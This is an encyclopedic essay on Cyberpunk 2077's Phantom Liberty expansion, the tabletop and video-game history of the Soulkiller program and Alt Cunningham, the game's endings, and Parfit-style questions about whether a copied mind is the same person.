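When V completes the shutdown, Cerberus attacks one last time but stops just short of V. V enters Songbird's memory of her Brooklyn apartment and can try to convince her that she is safe. VULKK's *Somewhat Damaged Walkthrough* (2023) describes her as briefly happy that somebody came for her. V then finds Songbird kneeling in the core, barely able to speak. She asks V to kill her because she doesn't have the strength to do it herself.

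If V agrees to kill Songbird, Reed is angry. Chard writes that he blames V and barely speaks on the drive back, while VULKK suggests he understands that V isn't at fault. Both accounts can be right, because according to Cyberpunk Wiki, he later meets V at the basketball court where they first met and admits that the choice was correct. Myers pays V 5,000 eurodollars, a poor reward given that V earlier needs 15,000 to buy information about the convoy. If V refuses to kill Songbird, Myers shakes V's hand and presents a medal.

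### The Erebus and the Canto

V can leave the bunker with plans for two weapons, the Erebus submachine gun and the Militech Canto Mk.6 cyberdeck. GameSpot's guide to *Cyberpunk 2077* places the gun's plans in a maintenance room and the cyberdeck's in a laboratory marked "Experimental Prototyping". Building either one requires the component that governed Cerberus's behaviour, found in its wreck. In a later quest, *This Corrosion*, a dealer named Yoko decodes the component for V. There is only one, so the player can build only one of the weapons.

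The Erebus does double damage to the head and pierces armour better than an ordinary gun. The game describes its bullets as carrying "dark energy from beyond the Blackwall". Its shots can also upload an attack that staggers people and gets stronger as they weaken, so even players with no interest in hacking can use the Blackwall.

The Canto gives V a quickhack called Blackwall Gateway. A quickhack is an attack that a netrunner sends to an enemy's implants or machines. Blackwall Gateway uses 12 units of the cyberdeck's memory and destroys the target's implants and nervous system. It can spread to five enemies within 20 metres, using more memory each time. It also shuts down nearby robots, drones and gun turrets.

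Game8 considers the Gateway weaker than it sounds, because it uploads slowly and makes it easy for enemies to trace V. The site says that ordinary hacks such as Short Circuit and Contagion easily outperform it, and recommends the Erebus for most players.

Using the Blackwall gradually destroys Songbird's mind, whereas V uses up memory that refills and risks being traced. A weapon that steadily destroyed the hero would be miserable to play with, so the designers had a good reason not to give V Songbird's illness. But the rules also make a forbidden weapon feel like any other expensive equipment, which is roughly how Myers treats it.

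A note in *最后防线* reports hints in the game that rogue AIs with a low opinion of human life live inside both weapons. The component from Cerberus would be an obvious way in for them. If a rogue AI was controlling Cerberus, V may have shut down the core of Cynosure and then carried part of that AI out of the building.

### Alt's warning

Alt Cunningham's warning makes more sense if something does live in the weapons. According to Cyberpunk Wiki, she gives it in the quest *Changes*, late in the main story, if V has acquired the Erebus or the Canto. Both come from Cynosure, so only a player who betrayed Songbird can hear it.

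In a conversation Warren reports in *Finish Phantom Liberty early if you want to hear Cyberpunk 2077’s new*, Alt tells V that the AIs beyond the wall want a physical "platform" through which they can act on the world. She suggests that the entities V met in the bunker could have taken over V's body. She says human technology is too crude to let them through in large numbers: "In limiting you, it limits them." But she says this won't last, and that V will speed up the change by carrying something that belongs to them, which she calls "A deadly weapon to you. A backdoor to the future for them."

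The events of the expansion support part of this. The AIs are already taking over Songbird, and one of them probably controls Cerberus, so crude technology doesn't keep them out of bodies altogether. It seems to prevent only large-scale possession, because few people have implants like Songbird's. If so, the danger would grow as such implants became cheaper and more common, even if the wall stayed as it was.

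Alt doesn't explain how a single gun or cyberdeck would speed this up. An AI inside the device might study the world from there, or engineers might copy the design. Alt is an unusual witness because she lives beyond the Blackwall herself, but she has no obvious reason to warn V about the other AIs there if they are harmless.

V can have a similar conversation with Anders Hellman, the engineer behind the Relic, about how rogue algorithms seem to have influenced the chip. If they did, V's use of the Blackwall may have a drawback after all, though neither weapon's rules include it.

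Many players took Alt's speech as a hint about the next game. GamesRadar+'s *Phantom Liberty players think they've found a tease for Cyberpunk 2077's sequel* (2023) quotes one who expected AIs to "possess people like demons" once implants become advanced enough. The idea is reasonable, since the expansion's director, Gabe Amatangelo, was leading work on the sequel. But GamesRadar+ cautioned that development had probably not begun, so the speech may have been written before anyone knew what the sequel would be about.

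### What critics made of it

Senior writer Magda Zych said the expansion extends the base game's themes to high-ranking politicians and state agencies. Yumol (2023), in *Monuments to Futility*, was not persuaded that it offered any new insight into them. In her view, Night City is so much worse than a real city that it comforts players instead of making them look at their own. Her example is the city's decision to exterminate its birds in 2063 to stop the spread of disease. Los Angeles, one of the places that inspired Night City, still has birds, but it also has homeless camps beneath empty apartment towers and a police force with military weapons.

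Yumol also argues that the expansion turns from politics to "timeless" questions about death, honour and fate. Songbird is a foil for V because both are determined to survive, and they can't both get what they want. Whatever the player chooses, the people in power stay in power. V helps decide who replaces Hansen in Dogtown, but Yumol expects little to change for its residents.

Yumol is right about the outcomes. Myers is still president in all four, and no court or newspaper holds her to account for breaking the ban on probing the Blackwall. The complaint that the story lacks political content is less convincing. The government recruits a young hacker with a threat, operates on her without consent and calls her return a rescue. V's cure depends on going along with this, so a player who wants V to live has a personal reason to accept the state's version of events. This is a fairly sharp criticism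 of state power, though Yumol could reasonably reply that it doesn't refer to any real government.

In Bullet Points Monthly, Yussef Cole sees in Reed the regret of an agent whose own side betrayed him and then forced him to betray others. At the end of the war in 2070, Arasaka made Reed's death a condition of the ceasefire, and Myers ordered Songbird to arrange it. According to Cyberpunk Wiki, which draws on the comic *Ten of Swords* (2023), Reed had given up his seat out of Night City to a younger agent whose bungled assassination had killed an admiral's family. When he asked Songbird for another way out, she directed him on to a train, where the door locked behind him and Arasaka's men shot him. He survived, called it "part of the job" and stayed loyal.

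Cole is too kind to Reed in using the word "forced", since nobody in the story is shown forcing him to threaten Songbird with NetWatch. Reed knows from what Myers did to him that he can't trust her promises, yet he still asks V to bring Songbird back to Myers. He seems to believe that he can protect Songbird inside the system, but the ending in which he no longer knows where she is suggests that he was wrong.

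Songbird also uses people. She led Reed into an ambush on Myers's orders and lies to V to save herself. GamesRadar+'s *After playing the scariest mission in Cyberpunk 2077* treats the bunker as V's punishment for turning against a powerful netrunner and for thinking a good deed in Dogtown could go unpunished. This reading fits the player's experience of being hunted, but it makes V the main victim of a quest in which Songbird loses her mind and may die.

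Cole's larger complaint is that the game's form interrupts its story. After an emotional scene, Reed drives off and leaves V to wait for days, and the player fills the time by stealing cars for a local fixer. Cole compares these chores to ICE because they keep the player away from the centre of the story. They also make the story less urgent, since Songbird's condition doesn't worsen until the player continues it.

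On 1 September 2025, CD Projekt Red posted a message in which President Myers invited "brave netrunners" to take a test and serve the NUSA against a "grave threat". Myers does not mention the threats or the surgery. GamesRadar+'s *CD Projekt Red is teasing something Cyberpunk 2077 shaped* (2025) reported that fans hoped for a sequel announcement or more missions with Songbird. The studio soon explained that the message marked the expansion's anniversary, according to Push Square's *Cyberpunk 2077 September Tease* (2025).

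## Soulkiller and the copying of Alt Cunningham

The Alt Cunningham who warns V about the Blackwall weapons has had no body since 2013. She wrote Soulkiller as a programmer at a company called ITS, and Arasaka later used it on her. The program copies a mind into data, and the games call the stored copy an engram. Johnny Silverhand also becomes one, as does V in some endings. The editions disagree about what Soulkiller does to a person, which makes it harder to say whether any of the three survives it.

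### What Alt built at ITS

The *Cyberpunk RED* rulebook gives two accounts of Soulkiller's origin. In *Never Fade Away*, the short story that opens the book, Alt starts with a storage matrix for artificial personalities, then finds that it can also hold a living person's mind and move it from a computer to a body and back again. She sees this as immortality. The book's timeline describes only the cloning project, in which the transfer into a body fails. The difference matters because in the story Alt stakes her life on getting back into her own body.

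Cyberpunk Wiki's biography of Alt is closer to the story. In it, her program lets a user's mind explore the Net independently of the body, and ITS turns it into a weapon that imprisons minds. Gamepressure's *Cyberpunk 2077 Without Secrets*, which draws on the *Cyberpunk 2020* manual, says Alt developed the program to protect ITS. These accounts may describe different stages of the same project. Alt ran the company's network security and wrote its software, and a program that could stop an intruder and keep everything the intruder knew would have been very useful to her employer. In the story, she hadn't known how to stop ITS from taking her work.

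### From the brain to the mainframe

People on the street in *Never Fade Away* know roughly what the ITS version does:

1. A netrunner breaks into a protected system.
2. Soulkiller, which is fixed in one part of that system, traces the netrunner's link back to the brain.
3. It tears out the netrunner's mind and recreates it in a frozen storage matrix inside the mainframe.

Soulkiller takes a person's knowledge as well as their personality. Alt later uses it on a guard and extracts the access codes for Arasaka's mainframe from his mind. The owner of an engram can therefore search it without the person's consent. In a second story in the rulebook, *The Fall of the Towers*, a netrunner handles Alt's own engram as a set of linked icons. They represent her personality, her memories and whatever else distinguishes her from an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's judgement), which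 even a top netrunner can't identify.

Soulkiller leaves the body without a mind. In *RED*, Alt's guards slump senseless in their chairs, and Alt still has a weak pulse some minutes after Soulkiller takes her. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the process also destroys the brain. Someone might be able to put a mind back into a body that is merely empty, but a destroyed brain would need repair first.

Soulkiller also needs an enormous computer. The journalist Thompson, a character in *Never Fade Away*, believes that only Arasaka's mainframes in Night City and Tokyo could run it. Arasaka wants a version that can travel through the Net and hunt its enemies, but this is difficult because the routines for navigating and making decisions take up a lot of memory, and Soulkiller already uses more than most machines have. Arasaka evidently got something that worked. According to the rulebook, the company used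 Soulkiller in the Fourth Corporate War to wipe out the best minds at a rival, Adrek Robotics.

### Never Fade Away

The story first appeared in the 1988 rulebook as an adventure for four players, and R. Talsorian Games reprinted it in *Cyberpunk 2020* and *RED*. Cyberpunk Wiki's *Never Fade Away* dates the story's events to 15 and 16 April 2013, while *RED*'s timeline puts Johnny's concert on 13 April.

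In *RED*'s account, three men in gang colours stop Johnny and Alt in an alley after a show. They cut Johnny open and take Alt. Thompson has been following her because he expected Arasaka to recruit her, by force if necessary. He doesn't step in, but he gets Johnny to a surgeon and tells him who the attackers were working for. Johnny hadn't known that his girlfriend wrote Soulkiller. He hires the mercenary Santiago and his partner, Rogue, for 30,000 eurodollars. Rogue is Johnny's former lover and would rather not help him.

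Alt wakes up in Arasaka's offices with an executive named Toshiro. At first she thinks this is an aggressive form of corporate recruitment, which she can accept. Then he asks about Soulkiller. She expects Arasaka to torture or kill her if she refuses to build it, and to use it on her if she complies. So she recreates the program while three netrunners watch, and hides a command in it that makes it obey her. The finished Soulkiller announces "I am" and calls her Mistress. This suggests it may be an AI, though the story doesn't develop the idea.

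Johnny plays a free concert in the park opposite the building, and about six thousand fans storm the lobby. Toshiro decides that Arasaka no longer needs Alt now that it has the program, and that her body is evidence. His bodyguard, Akira, holds her down while Toshiro runs Soulkiller on her.

Alt's hidden command works. From inside the mainframe, she turns Soulkiller on her three guards, moves twenty million dollars into an account in her name, and kills Akira with the room's security lasers. As she aims the lasers at Toshiro and prepares to return to her body, Rogue sets off a bomb in a lift to let the rescuers in. The lasers fire wildly, and Toshiro throws himself to the floor, knocking over the cyberdeck that connects Alt to her body.

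Johnny finds Alt's pulse but concludes that she is lost in the machine. He shoots Toshiro and carries Alt's body out while she screams at him from behind the monitors, where he can't hear her.

Cyberpunk Wiki's biography says that Johnny killed Alt by disconnecting her from the mainframe. In *RED*, Toshiro breaks the connection, and Johnny's mistake is to leave without trying to restore it. The 1988 book even gave the gamemaster a way to let the players save Alt, which, according to Cyberpunk Wiki, was to hook her back into the machine. The wiki doesn't count this as part of the official story, but the option suggests that Alt's body was still usable when Johnny gave up on her.

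### The night as Johnny remembers it

In *Cyberpunk 2077*, V relives these events through Johnny's memories in a quest also called *Never Fade Away*. In this version, Johnny disconnects Alt while her mind is still in the Net.

In *Transmission*, the entity beyond the Blackwall tells V what happened to Alt. According to Cyberpunk Wiki's summary, the entity explains that Johnny split her in two. Her engram stayed in the Net, and her consciousness stayed in her body and died in his arms. The entity says it is not Alt and only uses "her engramatic data". It kept her image because a mind left in the Net long enough goes insane, and Mikoshi, Arasaka's later store for engrams, didn't yet exist to protect it.

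This version makes Johnny more guilty and changes what Soulkiller does. In the tabletop story, the program seems to move Alt's mind out of her body, while in the video game it copies her mind, so there are briefly two of her. The entity also blames the disconnection and has no obvious reason to protect Arasaka, which gives players some reason to trust Johnny's memories, even though he is an engram that Arasaka made and kept for fifty years.

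The game's database entry on Alt, which the wiki reproduces, leaves out Johnny. In this version, Arasaka's theft of Soulkiller forces her to escape into cyberspace. The entry describes her as changed by her years beyond the Blackwall but does not suggest that the real Alt died in 2013.

### Alt's ten years in Arasaka's computers

Soon after the raid, Alt's digital self told Johnny she was in Arasaka Tower and asked him not to come, and he waited ten years before going after her.

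The *Firestorm* books of 1997, *Stormfront* and *Shockwave*, continue her story during the Fourth Corporate War. According to Cyberpunk Wiki, which cites both, Militech asks Alt to help destroy Soulkiller 2.0, a new version of the program. She agrees because she wants revenge on Arasaka, and she persuades Rache Bartmoss to help. Arasaka then captures her and forces her to write Soulkiller 3.0. A hidden command had freed her in 2013, but she doesn't seem to have been able to escape that way again.

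*RED* retells Alt's rescue in *The Fall of the Towers*. During the attack on Arasaka Tower in August 2023, the netrunner Spider Murphy finds Alt, tells her that Bartmoss is dead and loads her into a suitcase-sized portable memory store. She also releases a virus to erase Arasaka's records of Soulkiller. Then Adam Smasher, a heavily armed cyborg who works for Arasaka, arrives with troops. Murphy has no time to check her connections or look for enough space, so she throws the parts of Alt out into the Net, marked so that she can find them one day and put her friend back together. Gunfire destroys the memory store soon after.

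Two years later, Alt is founding a refuge for other digitised people. Neither the story nor the timeline explains who reassembled her or whether every part of her came back.

Johnny dies in the same fight when he steps into the open to distract Smasher, who cuts him in half with a shotgun. Before Murphy escapes, she pushes a data slug from Alt into the back of Johnny's skull and whispers an apology. *RED* doesn't reveal what was on it. According to the wiki, Alt gave Murphy a piece of Soulkiller, so Murphy was probably trying to copy Johnny before he died. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, Arasaka captures Johnny and uses Soulkiller on him. The two accounts could fit together if Arasaka recovered Murphy's copy from Johnny's body, but then his memory of being captured would be false.

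Murphy uses Soulkiller differently on an enemy. In *Shockwave*, according to Cyberpunk Wiki, she catches Kei Arasaka, a member of the family that owns the company, as he flees by submarine, and pressures him into running Soulkiller 3.0 on himself. The wiki calls this "seppuku", or ritual suicide. The program should have left an engram of him somewhere. Murphy evidently considers Kei dead, though she has just risked her life to save Alt, who is in the same condition. The wiki places this version of events in an alternate timeline, so Kei's death may not have happened this way in the history that leads to *RED*.

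### The refuge in Hong Kong

During the war, Arasaka and Militech spread engineered plagues to close each other's ports. Pondsmith and colleagues list Hong Kong, Shanghai, Busan and Long Beach among the targets, and report that China lost Hong Kong to a biological attack. In their timeline, Alt establishes the Ghost World in 2025 in the ruins of a city destroyed by a biological weapon, but the timeline doesn't name the city.

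Cyberpunk Wiki places the refuge in Hong Kong and calls it the Ghost Town, citing *Countdown to the Dark Future*, a series of Twitter posts by R. Talsorian Games. Earlier rumours had put it on a server in Night City or in the far north of Canada. *RED* also mentions a rumour that Alt has created several ghost towns around the Old Net, so Hong Kong may be only the best known.

A city emptied by plague suits digitised people because the disease kills the computers' owners but leaves the machines intact, whereas a nuclear bomb would destroy both. The digitised residents still need electricity and working hardware, and it isn't clear who maintains the power stations. They also need living people to leave Hong Kong alone, which gives Alt a practical reason to help NetWatch in the 2040s.

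In the *Never Fade Away* quest in *Cyberpunk 2077*, Johnny credits Alt with building a "Ghost City" for Kang Tao, a Chinese corporation. If he means something she did before her kidnapping, the city can't be a refuge for Soulkiller's later victims. The writers may have reused the name.

### Whether a copy is the same person

The refuge in Hong Kong saved Alt and the other residents only if an engram is the person it came from. One view is that people survive as long as their memory and character continue. The engram Murphy finds in 2023 answers to Alt's name, recognises her friend and is shocked to hear that Bartmoss is dead, so on this view it is Alt. The opposing view is that a person is tied to a particular living brain or body, so the engram is someone new who starts with Alt's memories.

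The philosopher Derek Parfit tested these views in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary machine, the teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body and sends the record to Mars, where a second machine builds a duplicate out of new matter. The duplicate remembers pressing the button on Earth and feels as if the journey has worked. Someone who thinks memory and character are enough for survival can call this a fast way to travel, but someone who thinks the body is essential will call it death, followed by the creation of a lookalike.

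Parfit then imagines a new scanner that leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. In the meantime, he can talk to his duplicate on Mars. Both remember the same childhood. If both were the original traveller, they would be the same person, but one is dying on Earth while the other is healthy on Mars. So continuity of memory and character can't by itself make someone the same person, because two people can have it at once.

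Defenders of the memory view can add a rule that a copy is the same person only if it has no rival. But Alt's survival in the Net would then depend, oddly, on whether her body, in another place, still had someone in it. Parfit instead gave up the assumption that identity is what matters. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarise his conclusion that a copy may not be me, but that I have as much reason to care about its future as about my own.

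The two versions of Alt's story match Parfit's two teletransporters fairly closely. In *RED*, her mind goes into the mainframe and leaves an empty body, as with the first teletransporter. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the original Alt lives long enough to die in Johnny's arms while the copy goes on, as with the second. This makes it much harder to say that the video game's engram is Alt, though Parfit would say that she still had reason to care what happened to it.

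A stricter objection is that even the first machine kills the person it copies. Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* describes the view that thought can't transfer to a different material, so a person whose mind moves from a brain to a computer ceases to exist. If that is right, Alt died in 2013 in every edition, and no better escape plan could have saved her. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that copying a mind into a computer raises no harder questions about identity than the older puzzle of a mind that moves into another body. *Cyberpunk 2077* contains both cases, since Johnny goes from his brain into a computer and then into V's brain. Anyone who accepts the second move needs a separate reason to reject the first.

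Memory also seems circular as a test of identity. As the blog Conscious Entities (2017) points out, calling a memory yours already assumes that you are the person who had the experience. Parfit and another philosopher, Sydney Shoemaker, replied with "quasi-memories", which feel like memories but may come from someone else's life, so nobody has to settle whose they are in advance. V remembers the 2013 raid from the inside without having been there, but a few borrowed memories like this don't turn V into Johnny. Anyone who bases identity on psychological continuity therefore has to require much more than vivid recollection, such as a large share of a person's memories together with their character and intentions.

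### Alt, Johnny and V

The three main cases differ in ways that matter to both views. V's case applies only if V enters Mikoshi with Alt's help.

| | Alt | Johnny | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the copy | Toshiro, with the program Alt built | Probably Spider Murphy in *RED*; Arasaka in *Cyberpunk 2077* | The entity that bears Alt's name |
| What happens to the body | Johnny carries it away, barely alive in *RED* and dying in *Cyberpunk 2077* | It dies in 2023; in *RED*, a rumour says a fan keeps it in cold storage | It survives, badly damaged |
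| Where the copy goes | Arasaka's mainframe, then the Net | Arasaka's storage, then the Relic in V's head | Mikoshi, then back to V's body or beyond the Blackwall |
| Whether it claims to be the original | Yes in *RED*; no in *Cyberpunk 2077* | It lives and speaks as Johnny | It carries on as V |

Johnny is the easiest case for the memory view of identity and the hardest for the bodily view. He has his old opinions and grudges, and people who knew him treat him as Johnny. Before the game came out, Gamepressure said that the figure on the chip would be only a digital representation, not Johnny himself. But if only the body counts, a Johnny who takes over V's body completely would be V, which almost no player would accept. A defender of the bodily view could answer that the brain's fine structure counts, and that the Relic destroys V by rewriting it. That is a better position, but it is much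 closer to the view that the pattern matters.

The gradual overwriting also resembles Parfit's Combined Spectrum, in which surgeons replace more and more of one person's cells with copies of another's, so that the memories and character change too. The first person is at one end of the range and the second is at the other, and no single cell marks the boundary. Moore and Gottlieb take this to show that the question "Is that still me?" is sometimes empty. There may likewise be a week in which V is neither clearly V nor clearly Johnny.

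V's copying looks the safest because the engram can return to the brain it came from, but according to Cyberpunk Wiki's summary, Soulkiller would kill V first. If a mind can't move from one material to another, V dies at that point, and the return creates a new person in V's old body. Someone who believes that people survive Parfit's teletransporter should find V's survival easier to accept, because most of V's original matter is still there.

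Alt is the only one of the three who denies being the original. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Cyberpunk 2077* likewise describes a rogue AI "patterned after" Johnny's dead girlfriend. Her denial is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a perfect copy and a true survivor would have the same memories, and neither could tell by introspection which it was. The engram also couldn't have observed Alt's consciousness staying behind in her body, because by then the engram was somewhere else.

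The engram does have good evidence that it has changed. Much of Alt's character seems to have gone over more than sixty years, and the database entry calls her bond with Johnny her last link to her past life. Parfit distinguished direct links of memory and character, which can weaken, from the chain that joins each day to the next, which can stay unbroken. The Alt of 2077 may still be joined to the Alt of 2013 by that chain but have lost many of the direct links. The same is true to some extent of a very old woman and the child she once was, so this would be a reason to care less about what became of the engram, but it wouldn't prove that Alt died in 2013.

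In *Cyberpunk 2077 as Philosophy*, the philosopher Chris Lay (2021) accepts that the game's story deals with threats to personal identity but argues that the real danger of enhancement is how easily corporations use it to keep control of society. Soulkiller supports this reading, because Arasaka's conduct is about equally bad whether or not the engram is Alt. If it is, Arasaka captured her a second time and put her to work on the weapon that took her body. If it isn't, Arasaka killed Alt, then captured someone else who believed she was Alt and put her to work on that weapon.

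Lay also finds that the game mostly discourages violent resistance and favours spiritual health and closer relationships. Johnny's raid illustrates the risk of violence. In the tabletop story, Alt had already beaten Arasaka from inside its mainframe when the bomb that let her rescuers in stopped her from returning to her body.

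## Mikoshi and the endings with Alt Cunningham

Fifty-four years after Johnny's last raid on Arasaka's headquarters in Night City, V can carry out another, this time with Alt's help. The target is Mikoshi, where Arasaka keeps its engrams. Alt agrees to separate V's mind from Johnny's in return for access to Mikoshi. She does so, but V's body turns out to be too badly damaged for V to live in it for long. She also forces the other minds in Mikoshi to merge with her, so it is unclear what happens to anyone who leaves with her afterwards.

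### The meeting beyond the Blackwall

In *Transmission*, the Voodoo Boys send V across the Blackwall, hoping Alt will show herself to someone she used to know. According to Cyberpunk Wiki, she recognises Johnny's engram and takes him and V to a safe place on the far side. Moyzhes and Sebag compare the scene to Dante's visit to purgatory, and the characters notice the likeness too.

There she tells Johnny that she isn't the woman he knew and that she keeps Alt's image only to stay sane. It isn't clear how an image could do that, though perhaps it gives a mind without a body a fixed idea of what it is. Either way, Johnny can't take her appearance as a sign that she still loves him.

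Alt is now a rogue AI, and the game's database entry on her calls her the most powerful "entity" on either side of the Blackwall. She may still have one human trait, the instinct to survive. In Bullet Points Monthly's *Glory* (2023), Reid McCarter recalls a conversation in which a digital character, evidently Alt, admits that this "animal instinct" has stayed with her since she lost her body. Another character replies that denying the instinct is also part of being human.

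### What each side wants

Alt doesn't see V's illness as her problem, so V and Johnny offer to get her into Mikoshi, which has the technology she would need to help V.

Simply taking the chip out won't work, because the two minds are no longer separate. In the quest *Life During Wartime*, Hellman, the Relic's engineer, tells V: "You're both yourself and Silverhand, simultaneously." Riccardo Montanari (2025), in *Never Fade Away*, an Italian study of the game and transhumanism, quotes the line to explain why each of them experiences the other's memories. Alt's plan has four steps:

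1. V lets her into Mikoshi.
2. She uses Soulkiller on V, which kills V and makes an engram.
3. She separates V's engram from Johnny's.
4. She writes V's engram back into V's brain, over the changes Johnny's has made there.

V knows that the cure involves dying. V also has to get Alt into Mikoshi before she provides it, and cannot make her keep her promise once she is inside.

Alt's motive is less clear. She could want revenge on Arasaka, which was her reason for helping Militech in the 2020s, or she could want Mikoshi's hardware. Her actions there suggest that she wants the minds stored in it. This would surprise anyone who knew her from *Cyberpunk RED*, in which she founds a refuge where Soulkiller's victims can go on living as separate people.

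### The attack on Arasaka Tower

The player chooses how to reach Mikoshi in the quest *Nocturne Op55N1*. Hanako Arasaka has offered V the company's help in return for help against her brother, Yorinobu. V's friend Misty then takes V up to a balcony to think it over with Johnny. The player's replies to Johnny decide which final mission follows (PowerPyx, *Cyberpunk 2077 Endings Guide*, 2023).

V can accept Hanako's offer or call Panam Palmer, whose nomad clan, the Aldecaldos, will help attack the tower. V can also let Johnny take over their body and ask Rogue for help, or commit suicide on the balcony. Destructoid's *Cyberpunk 2077 Johnny Silverhand Ending* reports a hidden option in which Johnny suggests storming the tower without anyone else if the player hesitates for about three minutes. If V dies on the way, the credits roll.

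Alt takes part only if V or Johnny attacks the tower. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, Johnny visits Rogue at the Afterlife, the mercenaries' bar she runs. According to Gamepressure, she confesses that she worked with Arasaka after his death and now regrets it. Johnny tells her he must reach an access point in the tower's basement and let Alt into the system. On the Aldecaldos' route, their leader, Saul, finds the access point on a terminal inside the building, according to Gamer Guides.

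Once Alt is in, she takes control of the tower and kills every employee in the area around Mikoshi, according to the wiki. She warns V that an elite soldier is on his way. The player has to defeat this soldier, Adam Smasher, who killed Johnny in the tabletop version of the 2023 raid.

Alt then destroys the virtual space inside Mikoshi and forces everyone in it to merge with her. Some had joined Secure Your Soul, Arasaka's programme for preserving clients' minds, and others were victims of Soulkiller.

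At the access point, Alt tells V to connect and get under the liquid to avoid burning up. The next scene, in the quest *Changes*, starts on the roof above the clinic of Viktor Vektor, V's doctor. In Gamepressure's account of Rogue's route, Johnny picks up a necklace with a bullet on it from a wall and then finds himself in cyberspace with V and Alt. Soulkiller has worked, and Johnny and V are now separate engrams.

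Alt then tells V and Johnny that V can't stay in the body for long. The Relic and the drugs V has taken have changed it, and its immune system is weak. If V goes back, Alt can't stabilise V's condition, and V will have about six months to live. The body would accept Johnny without trouble. Alt asks whichever of them doesn't take the body to come with her beyond the Blackwall.

Gamepressure attributes this late discovery to forgetfulness, which is hard to believe of the most powerful entity in the Net. Alt may have been unable to examine V's body properly until V connected to Mikoshi. Or she may have known earlier and kept quiet, because V would have had less reason to let her in. Nothing in the scene proves that she lied, but Alt already has everything she wanted when V hears the bad news.

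### The endings

Before the final mission, Misty can perform a tarot reading that names four possible endings. Moyzhes and Sebag note that neither she nor the cards' descriptions say exactly what happens in them. RPG Site's *Cyberpunk 2077 Endings guide* distinguishes the final missions from the epilogues, because several missions can lead to the same epilogue. It counts five endings in the original game and a sixth in *Phantom Liberty*.

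| Ending | Who keeps V's body | Who leaves with Alt | What happens to the stored minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Devil: V accepts Hanako's offer | V, for a few months, unless V has their mind stored | Nobody | They stay in Mikoshi, where V can join them |
| The Star: V attacks with the Aldecaldos | V, for about six months | Johnny | Alt absorbs them |
| The Sun: Johnny attacks with Rogue, or V attacks alone | V, for about six months | Johnny | Alt absorbs them |
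| Temperance: any of these attacks | Johnny | V | Alt absorbs them |
| V commits suicide or dies attacking alone | Nobody | Nobody | They stay in Mikoshi, unless V has already let Alt in |
| The Tower: the government treats V in *Phantom Liberty* | V, cured | Nobody | They presumably stay in Mikoshi |

None of the endings frees the stored minds. Either Arasaka keeps them or Alt absorbs them.

In the Devil ending, V helps Hanako defeat Yorinobu, and Arasaka's surgeons remove the Relic on a space station. Johnny is gone, but V is still dying. V can return to Earth or sign a contract that places their engram in Mikoshi until the company finds a body for it. Saburo Arasaka, whom his son Yorinobu murdered at the start of the game, returns from Mikoshi in Yorinobu's body.

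The Star is a gentler ending, in which V doesn't have to give up their body or go on a suicide mission. V leaves Night City with Panam and the Aldecaldos to look for another treatment. Gaffke's *Pawel Sasko revealed his favorite Cyberpunk 2077 ending* (December 2025) relays an interview in which Sasko, the lead quest designer, said the studio had expected this to be the most popular choice.

In the Sun ending, V takes over the Afterlife and becomes the legend they wanted to be. Mr. Blue Eyes, the watcher from the Peralez story, hires V to steal data on the clients of the Crystal Palace, an orbital casino, and offers a possible cure. Gamepressure describes V leaving a spacecraft to begin the robbery and then losing air from their suit. The credits start before the game shows the outcome.

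The Tower ending is available only to a player who has handed Songbird to the government. Government surgeons remove the Relic and save V's life, but V spends two years in a coma and can no longer use combat implants. By then, most of V's friends have moved on. In SegmentNext's account of the epilogue, *Things Done Changed*, two robbers mistake V, once the city's star mercenary, for a company employee and knock V down a flight of stairs.

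Johnny doesn't survive the operation. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Cyberpunk 2077's new ending is its most heartbreaking, and worth returning for* accuses V of choosing "self-centred pragmatism" over courage, and McCarter argues in Bullet Points Monthly that V's insistence on survival has led to ruin. Both judgments are too harsh. V betrayed Songbird and gave up Johnny, but much of V's loneliness comes from a two-year coma that V didn't choose, and this is the only version of V with a good chance of growing old.

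The writers wanted V to give up a lot for the cure. In GamesRadar+'s *Cyberpunk 2077 Phantom Liberty was never going to take place after the main story*, narrative director Igor Sarzyński said that "the cost of it had to be huge". In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Cyberpunk 2077 is "no place for happy endings"*, senior writer Magda Zych said that the game is noir, which by definition has no happy endings.

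### Temperance

In the Temperance ending, V gives up the body to Johnny and goes with Alt. In cyberspace, a well leads back to the body and a bridge leads to Alt. On the Aldecaldos' route, the player controls V, who tells the others that the body is Johnny's and crosses the bridge, as Fextralife's *New Dawn Fades* explains. On Rogue's route, the player controls Johnny, so he has to enter the well instead, according to Game8.

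In the epilogue, *New Dawn Fades*, Johnny wakes up in V's body in an apartment. He persuades a young neighbour, Steve, to drive him to a music shop, where he turns down a cheap guitar and pays for a real electric one. Steve then drives him to the columbarium, a building with niches for the dead. Johnny finds V's niche and puts the bullet necklace in it. If Rogue died helping him, he leaves her gun in her niche. Then he sends Steve home and takes a bus out of Night City.

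Johnny has changed a good deal since he first appeared in V's head and tried to kill them. In a farewell to the absent V, quoted by Montanari, he says, "I'm wiser now. And I don't plan to waste it."

The game never shows what V becomes. After V crosses the bridge or stays behind with Alt, the story follows Johnny and does not return to V. Johnny saw V leave but cannot know what happened next.

Alt has a niche in the same columbarium, and something that began as Alt is certainly still active in the Net. V's memorial is therefore poor evidence that nothing of V is left.

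### What may have happened to V

V might go on living as an engram. Alt's engram went into the Net in 2013 and still remembers Johnny in 2077, which gives some reason for hope. But her years beyond the Blackwall have also changed her greatly, which suggests that V wouldn't remain the same person for long.

V would also face the danger that made Alt keep her human image, and Alt has just destroyed Mikoshi, which protected engrams from that danger. Alt could teach V to do what she did or keep V somewhere safe, but she doesn't promise either.

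Another view is that V is dead, because V's body has a new owner and V's friends have lost V. But if Soulkiller kills a person for good, V also dies in the Star and the Sun, because Alt uses the program on V before anyone chooses who gets the body.

In GamingBolt's *The Five Year Interview* (2026), Sasko said it moves him when players who began by disliking Johnny give up V's body so that Johnny can live. He said the answer they had found was compassion. In the interview that Gaffke reported a month earlier, he had named Temperance as his favourite ending, though he told GamingBolt that he couldn't pick a single best one. He also said that the endings show different kinds of survival, including survival in other people's memories. Johnny's visit to the columbarium fits that kind well.

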